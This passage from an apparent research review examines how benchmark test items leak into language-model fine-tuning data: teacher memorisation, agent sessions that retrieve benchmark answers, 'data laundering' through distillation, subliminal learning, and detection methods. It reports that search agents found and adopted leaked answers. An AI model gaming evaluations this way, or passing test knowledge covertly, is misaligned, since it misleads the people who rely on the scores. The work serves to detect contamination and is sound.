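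However, Wu and colleagues obtained these figures without a chat template, the formatting that marks text as a conversation. Developers normally use one when generating completions, and the model may then treat the fragment as a user's message and output a clarifying question instead of continuing the text. Wu and colleagues report similar memorisation in Qwen3, the model series used to generate CHIMERA's solutions.

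More capable models have memorised test material too. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software problems, each with a human-written fix. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three models reproduced parts of the fixes or task descriptions. Gemini gave details of the description and the exact code changes when given only a task's identifier.

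GPT-5 was trying to extract this material, but OpenAI's researchers first noticed the problem during ordinary evaluation. One task's tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not mention. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django, the software involved, had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A student model trained on that reasoning would learn a detail that helps it pass the test. The prompt here was a test task, so a prompt check could have removed the example, but the same detail could appear in an answer to another question about Django.

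*LLM2LLM* (2024) directly tests whether teachers leak test items in normal use. The teacher wrote new examples based on training examples, and the researchers measured how many words each new example shared with the test items. For GSM8K, the highest overlap was 47%. For SNIPS and TREC, which consist of short commands and questions, the overlap was above 66% in 7.9% and 6.7% of the generated examples, respectively. Short texts of the same type can easily share that many words by chance, and the measure would miss most rewordings.

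There is therefore strong evidence that models can recite benchmarks. Little is known about how often they do so while writing ordinary training data, but the limited evidence suggests that it is uncommon.

### Solutions inside other work

Suppose a prompt asks for a program to track a bakery's stock, with an example to show that it works. The teacher's example has 14 trays of 12 rolls, with 95 sold, 9 given away and 64 left. The completion then contains the baker problem in different words. The teacher could have matched all four input numbers only from memory or by a remarkable coincidence.

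Code requires no such coincidence, because many programs need the same small functions. A prompt might ask for a program that tidies up survey data, and the teacher might include a function that turns a nested list such as `[1, [2, [3]]]` into `[1, 2, 3]`. That is also problem 297 in MBPP. Spiesberger and colleagues found a function in the Olmo 3 data that solves it:

| | MBPP problem and reference solution | Function in the Olmo 3 data |
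|---|---|---|
| Description | "Write a function to flatten a given nested list structure" | Takes "a list that may contain other lists" and returns all the elements in one list |
| Method | Keeps unfinished lists on a stack | Calls itself on each inner list |
| Inner list | `stack.append(list(next))` | `flattened_list.extend(...)` |
| Other element | `result_list.append(next)` | `flattened_list.append(element)` |
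| Order | Works from the end, then reverses the result | Works from the start |

The two functions do the same job but share hardly any code. The one in the Olmo 3 data comes from a collection used to train the base model, so it has no prompt. The fine-tuning data contains a similar function, but its prompt asks for a nested list to be flattened, so a check that compares prompts by meaning could find it. The pair illustrates what a completion could contain, but it is not a documented case of test content in the answer to a clean prompt.

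Riddell and colleagues provide broader evidence that solutions circulate without their questions. They slid a window across public code and kept the 500 passages closest to each reference solution by number of character edits. They then compared these passages with the solution using Dolos, a plagiarism detector that compares program structure and ignores names. They took the higher of the edit-based and structural similarities as the score, and counted a solution as seen if its score reached 100.

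One close match below that level was for an MBPP problem about checking whether all the numbers in a collection are different. The reference solution compares the length of the collection with the number of distinct elements. A function in The Stack called `is_simple(graph)` makes the same comparison but returns 1.0 and 0.0 instead of true and false. It scored 79 by characters and 93 by structure. Whoever wrote it was apparently working on graphs, so a description of their task might not have resembled the MBPP problem at all.

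By this measure, The Stack contained solutions to 18.9% of HumanEval problems and 20.8% of MBPP problems, even though its developers had already removed text that matched either benchmark. When Riddell and colleagues left out the MBPP problems whose solutions were in The Stack, the accuracy of the largest StarCoderBase model fell from 41.6% to 33.8%, so it must have solved about 71% of the omitted problems. Differences in difficulty may still explain part of the gap, although models trained on other code did not score higher on the omitted problems.

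This is good evidence that benchmark solutions appear in ordinary code, but it concerns pretraining. In fine-tuning data, the nearest documented cases are the problems in the Nemotron search whose solutions contain an answer from Humanity's Last Exam as an intermediate step. The prompts alone were enough to identify those problems. The harm is also less certain than when the data contains a complete test question and its solution. A student model that learns to flatten lists while tidying survey data has learned a useful skill, which it may not associate with the test question in particular.

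### Pages and files in agent sessions

An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps with tools such as a web browser. Developers record agents' sessions and train other models on them. Suppose a user asks how primary schools teach subtraction, and the agent opens a page with an exercise sheet that includes the baker problem and its answer. The page's text becomes part of the recorded session. A coding agent that opens a file of exercises would bring in test items the same way. A check that covers only user turns would include the question about schools but not the text of the page.

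The evidence that agents find test items comes from studies of benchmark testing. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) gave search agents questions from Humanity's Last Exam, SimpleQA and GPQA. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the benchmark with its correct answers on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share datasets. When the researchers blocked the site, accuracy on those questions dropped by about 15%.

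Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked beyond Hugging Face to forums, question banks and exam-preparation sites. A judge model decided whether the text that an agent had retrieved gave away the answer. For the agent they studied most closely, Tongyi DeepResearch, their counts give these results on six sets of medical questions:

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer retrieved |
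|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 (7.7%) |
| Medbullets | 298 | 9 (3.0%) |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 3 (2.0%) |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) |

The older benchmarks generally fared worse, probably because more sites have copied them. Agents also tended to adopt an answer once they found it, even if their reasoning had been leading to a different one.

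These results do not measure contamination of training data, because the agents were working on the test questions themselves, and those requests are the most likely to lead to copies of the test. A developer who had checked the prompts would have removed them, and a question about how schools teach subtraction is much less likely to lead to a benchmark. Because agents find test items so easily, it is reasonable to infer that some recorded sessions contain them, but the rate could be very low.

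Even agents that work on benchmark tasks do not always retrieve the solutions. *Agent2World* (2025) covers agents that write formal models of an environment in Python or a planning language. The researchers compared everything their search agent retrieved against the reference solutions and found no shared run of ten tokens on any of three benchmarks. This rules out exact copies of that length, but a page could still have contained the same program with different names.

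The way developers train on sessions also limits the damage. *Youtu-LLM* (2025), which describes a small model for agent tasks, excludes tool responses, system prompts and user queries from the training loss. A student trained this way sees the exercise sheet as context but does not learn to reproduce it. It still learns to produce whatever the agent wrote afterwards, and Han and colleagues report that agents often remarked in their reasoning that they had found the question and its answer. Masking the web page therefore does not help if the agent copies the baker problem into its notes.

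At least one team checks for this. *TrajLong* (2026), a method for training models on long texts and agent sessions, searches raw sessions for benchmark items by both wording and meaning. It also generates question–answer pairs from the sessions and searches those. If either search finds a match, it discards the whole session and everything derived from it. *TrajLong* treats the risk as serious, but no leak through a released set of agent sessions seems to have been documented yet.

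### Why a rewritten solution is hard to match

Solutions are harder to find in a completion than copied questions, because there are many ways to write the same one. Here is a five-line program for the baker problem:

```python
baked = 14 * 12
sold = 95
given = 9
left = baked - sold - given
print(left)
```

A teacher might solve it like this:

```python
gift = 9
morning = 95
gone = morning + gift
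stock = 12 * 14
print(stock - gone)
```

Both programs print 64. The next table shows the effect of different changes. Each name, number and symbol counts as one token, and line breaks don't count. The original has 22 tokens.

| Change to the original | Longest shared run | Coverage by 8-grams |
|---|---|---|
| All four variables renamed | 4 | 0/22 |
| First line moved below the third | 11 | 11/22 |
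| The teacher's version above | 2 | 0/22 |

Renaming the variables removes every shared 8-gram. Moving one line reduces coverage to exactly 50%, and the Tülu 3 rule requires more than 50%. Prose solutions can vary just as much. One might subtract 95 and then 9 from 168, while another first adds 95 and 9 to get the 104 rolls that leave the shop. The only number both are certain to have at the end is 64.

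Tools that compare the structure of programs can ignore changed names, but they can miss other kinds of copying. Riddell and colleagues found a near-copy of an MBPP solution in which most of the lines were commented out, so the computer would skip them. It scored 91 for character similarity and 0 for structural similarity, although a model would still learn from the text in those lines.

Spiesberger and colleagues tried several existing methods on the pairs they had confirmed as semantic duplicates. A method for finding cloned code removed 0.21% of the MBPP pairs, and embeddings designed for code removed 0.20%. All the methods together, including the n-gram searches that several developers use, removed 0.57%. Many of these pairs share only an algorithm, which a clone detector should not be expected to match. But about 30% of the pairs restate or translate the test problem, and even if every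 removed pair came from that group, the methods would have caught only about 2% of it.

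## Can a teacher pass on test knowledge without any shared text?

A contaminated teacher might help a student solve the baker problem even if it writes only about trains and fences. Unless the teacher recites test questions in its answers, comparing texts cannot reveal the cause. At best, a record of which model wrote the data would give a reason to suspect contamination.

How much a teacher can pass on depends on what the student receives. In sequence distillation, the student trains only on text sampled from the teacher, as with most of the fine-tuning data discussed so far. In logit distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token. If the teacher writes that a fence needs "posts", the text shows only that word, while the probabilities also show how likely "rails" was. The clearest evidence that memorised test answers can pass through unrelated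 data comes from logit distillation.

### Laundering a test through another dataset

Mansurov, Sakip and Aji (2024), in *Data Laundering*, demonstrated the effect for multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained a teacher on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and their answers. A student then learned from the teacher's responses to other multiple-choice questions, either medical ones (MedMCQA) or reading comprehension (RACE). The student never trained on GPQA. Its loss had two parts:

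$$L = (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{hard}} + \alpha\,L_{\text{soft}}$$

$L_{\text{hard}}$ measures errors on the medical or reading questions, and $L_{\text{soft}}$ measures how far the student's scores for the answer options are from the teacher's. The main runs used $\alpha = 1$, so the student learned only from the teacher's scores. These are the students' results on GPQA Diamond, in percent:

| Student | Contaminated teacher | Via MedMCQA | Via RACE |
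|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 2 layers | BERT, 2 layers | 73.9 | 69.2 |
| BERT, 2 layers | BERT, 12 layers | 59.4 | 46.4 |
| GPT-2, 2 layers | GPT-2, 2 layers | 43.0 | 35.4 |
| GPT-2, 12 layers | GPT-2, 12 layers | 50.3 | 41.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.2 3B | 39.4 | 35.4 |

Without a contaminated teacher, the 2-layer BERT and GPT-2 models scored 26% and 27%, about what guessing would give. With one, BERT's best score was close to the 77.3% of OpenAI's o1, the strongest model in the comparison. BERT is an early language model, and a two-layer version cannot solve graduate-level science problems, so it must have picked up the memorised answers. The Llama result is harder to interpret because it has no clean baseline.

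Raising $\alpha$, which sets the teacher's influence, from 0 to 0.1 increased the 2-layer BERT's score from 25.8% to 48.5%. Training on just 500 medical questions gave a score of 49.0%, compared with 74.8% for 20,000. When each student became the teacher of the next, the fifth in the chain still scored 72.2%.

Even when random characters replaced all the medical questions and options in its training data, the student scored 49.0%. It apparently learned how the teacher turns any text into scores, and acquired the teacher's memorised answers in the process.

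This is strong evidence about small classifiers that learn from a teacher's scores, but much weaker evidence about ordinary fine-tuning data. A written answer gives the student only the option the teacher chose, not the teacher's score for every option. The teacher had also just been trained only on the test, whereas a few leaked questions would normally be a tiny part of a teacher's training data.

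### A parallel case in search

*Training on the Test Model* (Kalal, Parry and MacAvaney, 2024) studies a lower level of contamination in models that rank search results. The test for these models consists of queries and human judgements of which documents are relevant. Test data made up less than 0.1% of the contaminated teacher's training examples. Students then learned from the teacher's rankings for ordinary web queries.

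Some students received only the order of the documents, without the teacher's scores, which is closer to learning from text. The table gives their results on a scale from 0 to 1 that rates the top ten documents:

| Test | Student of clean teacher | Student of contaminated teacher |
|---|---|---|
| TREC COVID | 0.604 | 0.718 |
| Deep Learning 2019 | 0.698 | 0.715 |
| Deep Learning 2020 | 0.705 | 0.686 |

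Only the gain on TREC COVID is large, and some of it may be legitimate. That test covers medical articles, which are unlike the web pages in the rest of the training data, so the teacher may have learned about medical searches in general from the test examples.

The leaked examples evidently also worked as useful training data. Among students that learned from scores, those whose teacher had seen TREC COVID reached 0.717 on Deep Learning 2019, compared with 0.707 for students whose teacher had seen Deep Learning 2019 itself and 0.704 for students of a clean teacher.

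Research on memorisation in general gives mixed results. Dankers and Raunak's *Memorization Inheritance in Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation for Neural Machine Translation* (2025) found that students trained on a teacher's translations memorised more of the original data than models of the same size trained on it directly. *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that distillation reduced memorisation. In both cases, though, the student trained on the same dataset as the teacher or on the teacher's translations of it, so neither result applies to unrelated prompts.

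### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a teacher can pass on its traits through text unrelated to those traits, which they called subliminal learning. In their main experiment, they instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every completion that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student became much more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

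The effect depended on the teacher and student starting from the same trained model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls* that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise the theoretical explanation, and a simplified version makes clear why the base matters. Let teacher and student start from the same parameters, and let training on the test change the teacher's parameters by a small amount $\Delta_T$. Let the matrix $J$ convert a small change in parameters into the resulting change in outputs on the unrelated prompts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes one small step of size $\eta$ to reduce the squared difference, its own parameters change by

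$$\Delta_S = \eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore moves partly in the direction the teacher took when it learned the test, whatever the prompts are about. The only exception is when learning the test left the teacher's outputs on those prompts unchanged. The argument does not show how far the student moves, or whether that is far enough to answer any test question. If the student starts from different parameters, its outputs differ from the teacher's for many other reasons, and the guarantee no longer holds.

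*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) traces most of the effect to a single shift in the model's internal activations, which the student learns to reproduce. The same shift represents something different in another model. A single shift might well encode a fondness for owls, but it seems much less likely to encode the answers to 198 science questions.

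Dubiński and colleagues therefore tested whether more complex abilities can pass between models through unrelated text. They trained a Qwen3.6 model to count letters in lists of words, which raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 97.6%. The model then answered 11,000 everyday requests, from which the researchers had removed anything about counting or spelling. A student model with the same base reached 44.1% after training on these answers. A student trained on answers from the original model, which had not been trained to count, stayed at 26.6%. In a variant that trained only the model's attention layers, the student reached 59.8%.

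These are averages over three runs on 3,300 test items, so the effect is well established. But letter counting is a general skill the student already had to some degree, not a set of memorised answers.

A second task was more like memorising a test. The teacher learned an arbitrary rule, generated by a small random neural network, that turns four integers into four others. Students that matched the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text learned part of the rule. A student that trained only on the sampled text learned none of it, and its predictions were no better than always giving the average output. It did learn the answer format, since all of its responses consisted of four integers, compared with 0.1% before training.

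### Number sequences and everyday questions

Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, tested whether text alone can pass on knowledge of a benchmark. They fine-tuned two teachers, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 4 E4B, to answer the 448 questions of the main GPQA set with a single letter. That set includes all 198 Diamond questions. The teachers then scored 56.6% and 64.7% on GPQA Diamond, so they had memorised it only in part.

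Each teacher then produced two datasets of 3,000 examples. One contained continuations of number sequences. The other contained answers to general questions from Dolly, a public collection of instructions and responses. Neither dataset included any question, option or answer letter from the benchmark. Each teacher had one student that started from the same model and one smaller student from the same family. These are the students' scores on GPQA Diamond:

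| Student | Before | Number sequences | Dolly answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B (same model as teacher) | 24.20 | 27.27 (+3.07) | 27.27 (+3.07) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 26.26 | 29.80 (+3.54) | 31.31 (+5.05) |
| Gemma 4 E4B (same model as teacher) | 29.29 | 31.31 (+2.02) | 35.86 (+6.57) |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 25.25 | 29.29 (+4.04) | 29.80 (+4.55) |
| Average | 26.25 | 29.42 (+3.17) | 31.06 (+4.81) |

The researchers also trained students to match the teachers' probabilities on the same texts. These students gained an average of 1.90 points with number sequences and 4.81 with Dolly, no more than the students trained only on the text. If hidden test knowledge caused the gains, matching probabilities should have produced larger ones, because the probabilities should carry more of that knowledge than the text does.

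Any extra training might change a score, so Mansurov and colleagues repeated the experiment for Qwen3-0.6B with a clean teacher, the original Qwen3-1.7B. They did the same for ARC-Challenge, the set of school science questions:

| Benchmark | Training text | Clean teacher | Benchmark-trained teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Number sequences | 28.28 | 29.80 | 1.52 |
| GPQA Diamond | Dolly answers | 26.26 | 31.31 | 5.05 |
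| ARC-Challenge | Number sequences | 47.44 | 56.31 | 8.87 |
| ARC-Challenge | Dolly answers | 49.23 | 57.25 | 8.02 |

More than half of this student's gain on GPQA from number sequences also appeared with the clean teacher. With Dolly answers, the clean teacher had no effect.

### How much could be chance?

GPQA Diamond is a small test. For a model that answers 30% of its 198 questions correctly, the standard error is

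$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{198}} \approx 0.033$$

or about 3.3 points. The difference between two models' scores has a standard error of up to about 4.6 points, though less if the models mostly succeed on the same questions.

In the clean-teacher comparison, the 1.52-point gap for number sequences is three questions, which could easily be chance. The 5.05-point gap for Dolly answers is ten questions. Chance would be a poor explanation if the student of the benchmark-trained teacher got ten questions right that the other student missed, and missed none that the other got right. But if those numbers were 25 and 15, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. Such a split is quite plausible for models that are nearly guessing.

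All eight scores in the GPQA table rose, which is unlikely to be pure luck. But the eight results are not independent, because the students all took the same 198 questions and each pair learned from the same teacher. The clean-teacher control covers only one of the four students. If clean number sequences had raised the other three by the same 2.02 points, only about one point of the 3.17-point average would remain.

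Each result also comes from a single training run, a limitation that Mansurov and colleagues acknowledge. This adds uncertainty that the standard errors above do not include.

### Test answers, or practice at answering?

The ARC-Challenge results are much less likely to be chance. That test has more than a thousand questions, so each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the differences exceed eight points. But Mansurov and colleagues treat the gains as a transfer of task knowledge, not as contamination, because the teacher trained only on ARC's separate training questions. They did use test scores to choose which version of the teacher to keep.

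This also weakens the case for contamination on GPQA. If a teacher that has never trained on the test can raise a student's score by eight points, a smaller rise on GPQA could happen without leaked answers. The GPQA teacher may have passed on some general skill at science questions, or just at picking a letter.

The scoring method makes the second possibility quite likely. The students wrote no reasoning, and the researchers took the letter to which a model assigned the highest probability as its answer. Gemma 4 E4B scored only 29.3% this way before distillation, but 58.6% in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), where it could reason first. Gemma 4 E2B's scores were 25.3% and 43.4%. Reasoning surely accounts for much of the gap, but the letter-only scores probably also understate the models' knowledge. A small improvement in how they turn that knowledge into a letter could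 raise their scores by several points. The student in the random-network experiment made this kind of improvement, learning the format but not the content.

The clean teacher cannot rule this out, because only the other teacher got extra training in answering multiple-choice questions with a single letter. A better control would be a teacher trained on the 250 questions in the main GPQA set that are not in Diamond. It would get similar practice with the subjects and format, but none of the test answers. If its students improved just as much on GPQA Diamond, the leaked answers would not be the cause.

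### Do the gains fit the shared-base condition?

Students that started from the same model as their teacher did not improve most on GPQA, although they should have if subliminal learning explains the gains. With number sequences, the two same-model students gained 2.5 points on average and the two smaller students gained 3.8. With Dolly answers, both pairs gained 4.8.

The smaller students are different models, not trimmed copies of their teachers with the same parameters. Gemma 4 E2B has 35 layers and E4B has 42, and Google DeepMind lists a separate pretraining set-up for each. Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B also differ in size. Models in one family still share features such as training data and a tokenizer, which might allow some of the effect to occur.

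Some transfer is possible without a shared base. Tang and colleagues found that preferences for animals can pass through number sequences between models with different starting parameters, sizes and architectures, though the effect was far weaker than between copies of the same model. With copies of the same small model, 97% of students ended up with a stronger preference than every control student, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. Between models of 160 million and 410 million parameters, the figures were 18% and 1.9 points. Dubiński and colleagues found no transfer of letter counting from Qwen to Nemotron. The Nemotron student scored 9.5%, and its control scored 9.3%.

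The small amount of data is another reason for doubt. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen2.5 teacher instructed to love cats wrote 25,800 number sequences. When trained on these, a student whose parameters could all change named the cat as its favourite animal only 3% of the time, while a student with a low-rank adapter, which restricts how training can change the model, did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, both kinds of student picked up the preference strongly. Mansurov and colleagues let all parameters change and used only 3,000 sequences, so a hidden transfer of test answers would be surprising. However, fine-tuning a teacher may leave a stronger trace than instructing it to love cats.

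For Dolly answers, a simpler explanation does not require the teacher and student to share a base model. A teacher that has just trained on hundreds of science questions may write slightly more accurate or concise answers to other questions, and any student could learn from those. Feng and colleagues point to similar evidence from a related experiment, in which preferences passed between different models through ordinary written answers. Those answers contained subtle traces of the preference that people and language models could often identify.

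The ARC results do not fit the condition neatly either. Qwen3-0.6B gained more than Qwen3-1.7B, although only the larger student shared the teacher's base. The Gemma students barely changed, possibly because their teacher had nothing new to pass on. The teacher scored 88.6% after its ARC training, slightly below its original score. Mansurov and colleagues suggest instead that Gemma 4 E4B had little room to improve from 89.4%, but this seems less likely because E2B started at 77.8% and still gained at most 0.3 points from the teacher's text.

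### An experiment at realistic scale

There is good evidence that small models can learn memorised test answers from a teacher's output scores on unrelated questions, and that a student can learn a general skill from a teacher's text on unrelated topics when both start from the same base model. Nobody has yet shown convincingly that text alone can pass on the answers to particular test questions.

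Ordinary fine-tuning differs from these experiments in ways that could make hidden transfer weaker or stronger. Lambert and colleagues trained Llama models on completions from GPT-4o and Claude, so teacher and student had different bases, which should make hidden transfer weak. But they used 939,344 examples rather than 3,000, and Feng and colleagues found that more data strengthened the effect. The risk seems greatest when developers train a model on large amounts of text from an earlier version of the same model, because teacher and student then also share a base.

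Researchers could measure the effect by dividing a large benchmark, such as MMLU-Pro (12,032 questions), into two random halves. They would train one copy of a teacher on the first half and another copy on the second, with the test questions making up a small part of a large, varied dataset. Both copies would then answer the same several hundred thousand unrelated prompts. The researchers would remove any answer that contained test material, then train a student on each teacher's remaining answers, repeating this with several random seeds.

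For each question, researchers could compare the student whose teacher had seen it with the student whose teacher had not. Better formatting and general knowledge would help equally on both halves of the questions, so the difference in scores would reflect only the leaked questions. With 12,032 questions, the standard error from the choice of questions would be at most about 0.65 points, small enough to detect a leak worth two points. Running the experiment with both a student from the teacher's own base model and one from an unrelated base model would also show whether developers who use another company's model as a teacher need to worry.

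## What can be checked besides the prompts?

Developers can also search the completions, trace which models wrote them, and test the finished model for signs that it was trained on a benchmark. These checks differ widely in the effort they take, and none detects every way test content can get into the training data.

### Searching every turn

The simplest extension of a prompt-only check is to run an n-gram search over the whole conversation. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (*Rufus-Air*, 2026) did this for an Amazon model's fine-tuning data, which had about 9 million examples from 17 public datasets. They joined all the turns of each example into one text, including system messages, model responses and tool outputs. They then took about 20 evenly spaced 8-word phrases from each test item and removed any training example that contained at least half of the phrases from any one item.

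This search would find the baker problem in a teacher's set of three word problems, or in a web page that an agent had opened. Unlike the Tülu 3 rule, it would also find the problem if a user had typed its first 15 words in one message and the other 15 in the next, because 16 of its 23 8-grams would remain intact. The search would still miss the problem if it had been reworded.

Chang and colleagues searched for ten benchmarks this way and removed 3,529 examples. Of these, 3,321 matched Terminal-Bench 2.0 and came from a single synthetic dataset of command-line tasks. Another 130 matched IFBench, 57 matched a verified version of Humanity's Last Exam and 21 matched IFEval, a test of instruction following. The other six benchmarks had no confirmed matches.

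The reported removals are broken down by benchmark, not by turn, so they don't show how many matches a prompt-only check would have missed. Such a check might have found most of the Terminal-Bench matches, because task descriptions usually appear in prompts. A developer who already searches every turn could easily measure what a prompt-only check misses by counting the matches that occur only in completions.

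Searching more text also produces more false matches. The search returned 11,874 candidates for SWE-bench Verified, over three times the number of examples removed. Chang and colleagues had to look at the matches to trace them to standard code for running software tests, which one benchmark task contained. They kept these candidates in the training data.

For seven mathematics and science tests, the researchers searched for every 8-word phrase and also used embeddings, checking the closest matches by hand. The phrase search found 26 contaminated pairs of training example and test problem, and the embeddings led to another 42. Most of the 68 pairs were exact or lightly reformatted copies of AIME 2024 problems, so small formatting changes may have hidden some copies from the phrase search. The pairs involved only 58 training examples, but the researchers removed 658, a tiny fraction of the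 dataset, to cover borderline cases.

### Scoring the question and the answer

A search of whole conversations can use the benchmark's answers as well as its questions. The Allen Institute for AI released a tool for this, called decon, with its Olmo 3 models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes how a slightly modified version works:

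1. It splits each benchmark item into a question, an answer and, where there is one, a reading passage.
2. It builds an index of the items' n-grams and looks for them in each training document. For questions, the developers raised the minimum length from 5 tokens to 8.
3. When it finds a match, it extends the match token by token.
4. It scores the overlap, giving rare n-grams more weight than common ones and requiring a closer match for short items.
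5. It removes the whole document if the score is 0.85 or higher.

A simplified formula shows the effect of the weights. Let $Q$ be the n-grams of a test question, $M$ the ones that also occur in the matching text, and $w(g)$ a weight that is larger for rarer n-grams:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\sum_{g \in M} w(g)}{\sum_{g \in Q} w(g)}$$

The baker problem ends with "How many rolls does she have left to sell", which contains two of the problem's 23 8-grams. If all 8-grams counted equally, another exercise with the same ending would have an overlap of 9%. If these two had a weight of 1 and the rest a weight of 5, the overlap would be 2%.

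The answer also affects the score, so a document that copies only the question scores lower than one that copies both the question and the answer. This makes accidental matches less likely, but it is unhelpful for regenerated completions. A training example with the baker problem and a new solution may score lower than one with the benchmark's own solution, although both teach the student that the answer is 64. A developer who uses decon on such data could avoid this by scoring only the question.

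Having the tool does not guarantee clean data. For its RL-Zero experiments, which apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, the *Olmo 3* team also removed overlap between the reinforcement-learning data and the data from earlier training stages, to prevent leakage between stages from distorting the experiments. Yet Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of about half of the ZebraLogic puzzles in Olmo 3's reinforcement-learning data.

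### Four low rates and what they measure

The K2-Horizon developers compared their training data with 208 benchmarks. The highest match rate was 0.026% of documents, in a dataset of fine-tuning conversations rewritten as plain text for pretraining. These documents include the reasoning and responses, so the search also covered completions. The next highest rate, 0.017%, was for texts that a language model wrote from retrieved web pages.

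After looking at the results, the developers removed matches only for the 18 benchmarks they report scores on. Matches with the others stayed in the data, which matters to anyone who later tests the models on those benchmarks.

Even a very low rate can involve many test questions when the corpus is large. The developers' main count has 197,149 matches in 88,625 documents, about 85% of them with MMLU or its harder version, MMLU-Pro. The 5,218 matches with GSM8K were in only 966 documents, an average of more than five per document, so some of these documents are probably copies of large parts of the test. About 172,000 of all the matches scored at least 0.95. Either most of the test material in the corpus was copied almost exactly, or the threshold of 0.85 left many altered copies in place.

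Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, checked web pages that small language models had rewritten as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematics problems. They flagged a document if it shared at least one 10-gram with any test item. In the worst case, tutorials written by Llama 3.2, they flagged 5,991 of 10,546,863 documents (0.057%).

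Niklaus and colleagues also compared the rewritten text with its source. The rewritten text averaged 735 flagged documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 for the original web pages. They conclude that rewriting does not amplify contamination. But rewriting breaks up n-grams whether or not it removes the test content. If a model turns a web page containing the baker problem into a tutorial about subtraction, the match may disappear while the calculation and the answer remain. We would therefore expect a lower rate even if every leaked question had survived in new words.

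In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) report a much higher rate. They trained models for cybersecurity and compared every field and turn of their training examples with the benchmarks' prompts, reference answers and task instructions. They removed any example that shared even one 13-gram with any of these. This check and their other precautions together removed about 3.78% of the candidate examples for mid-training and fine-tuning.

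| Data | Rule for removing or flagging an example | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues, fine-tuning data | Half of about 20 sampled 8-word phrases, plus closer checks for mathematics and science | 0.046% |
| *K2-Horizon*, worst dataset | Weighted score of at least 0.85 | 0.026% |
| Niklaus and colleagues, worst case | One shared 10-gram | 0.057% |
| Ovadia and colleagues, mid-training and fine-tuning data | One shared 13-gram, plus other precautions | 3.78% |

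Many of the examples removed from the MiST data may not have revealed any benchmark answers, so the MiST figure does not mean that its data was 145 times as contaminated as the worst K2-Horizon dataset. Cybersecurity benchmarks and training data both draw on the same public descriptions of software flaws. One shared sentence from such a description, or a shared line of instructions, can contain a matching 13-gram, which is enough to remove an example.

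### Why low rates say little about reworded answers

Suppose that a share $c$ of the documents contains copied test material and a share $w$ contains reworded test material. If a search finds a fraction $r_c$ of the copies and $r_w$ of the rewordings, and no document contains both, the share that it flags correctly is

$$\text{found} = r_c\,c + r_w\,w$$

When $r_w$ is close to zero, this figure depends almost entirely on the copies, so a result of 0.026% is compatible with no reworded test material or with reworded material in 1% of documents. The evidence suggests that $r_w$ is very small. When Spiesberger and colleagues tried existing methods on confirmed semantic duplicates from MBPP, together they removed only 0.57% of the pairs. The K2-Horizon developers acknowledge that their search will not find paraphrased or translated items.

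Rewording matters more for completions than for prompts. Test questions often get into prompts by being copied, for example when a user pastes one into a chatbot. A completion is usually new text, so any test solution in it is likely to be worded differently from the original.

Adding the reference answers to the search helps only when they are long. Most of the tests in the MiST project are multiple choice, and a search for answers as short as "B" would flag large amounts of clean data. Numbers are little better. Suppose that a long completion contains 100 numbers and that 1% of the numbers in such text are 64. The chance that a clean completion contains the baker problem's answer is then

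$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

A short answer is useful as confirmation, once a search has found something that looks like the question. By itself it identifies nothing.

### Searching completions by meaning

A developer could also apply embeddings and a judge model to the completions, as NVIDIA did with prompts. This takes more computation because completions are longer, so the developer would have to divide each one into short passages and embed them separately.

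The K2-Horizon team's work on another task suggests that this is practical. To find source material for synthetic texts, the team built a search engine that holds embeddings of 4 billion passages of up to 128 tokens each. Even if every example in the Tülu 3 fine-tuning data were as long as training allowed, the data would come to about 30 million passages of that length, less than 1% of the K2-Horizon index. One machine with eight graphics processors ran 1,000 queries in 53 seconds. At that speed, it could look up 30,000 test questions in under half an hour. Using overlapping passages would double the size of the Tülu 3 index, but it would still be less than 2% of the size of K2-Horizon's.

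The developer would then run a judge model on the closest passages for each question. The number of calls depends mainly on how many passages the developer shortlists per question, so long completions would not necessarily add many calls.

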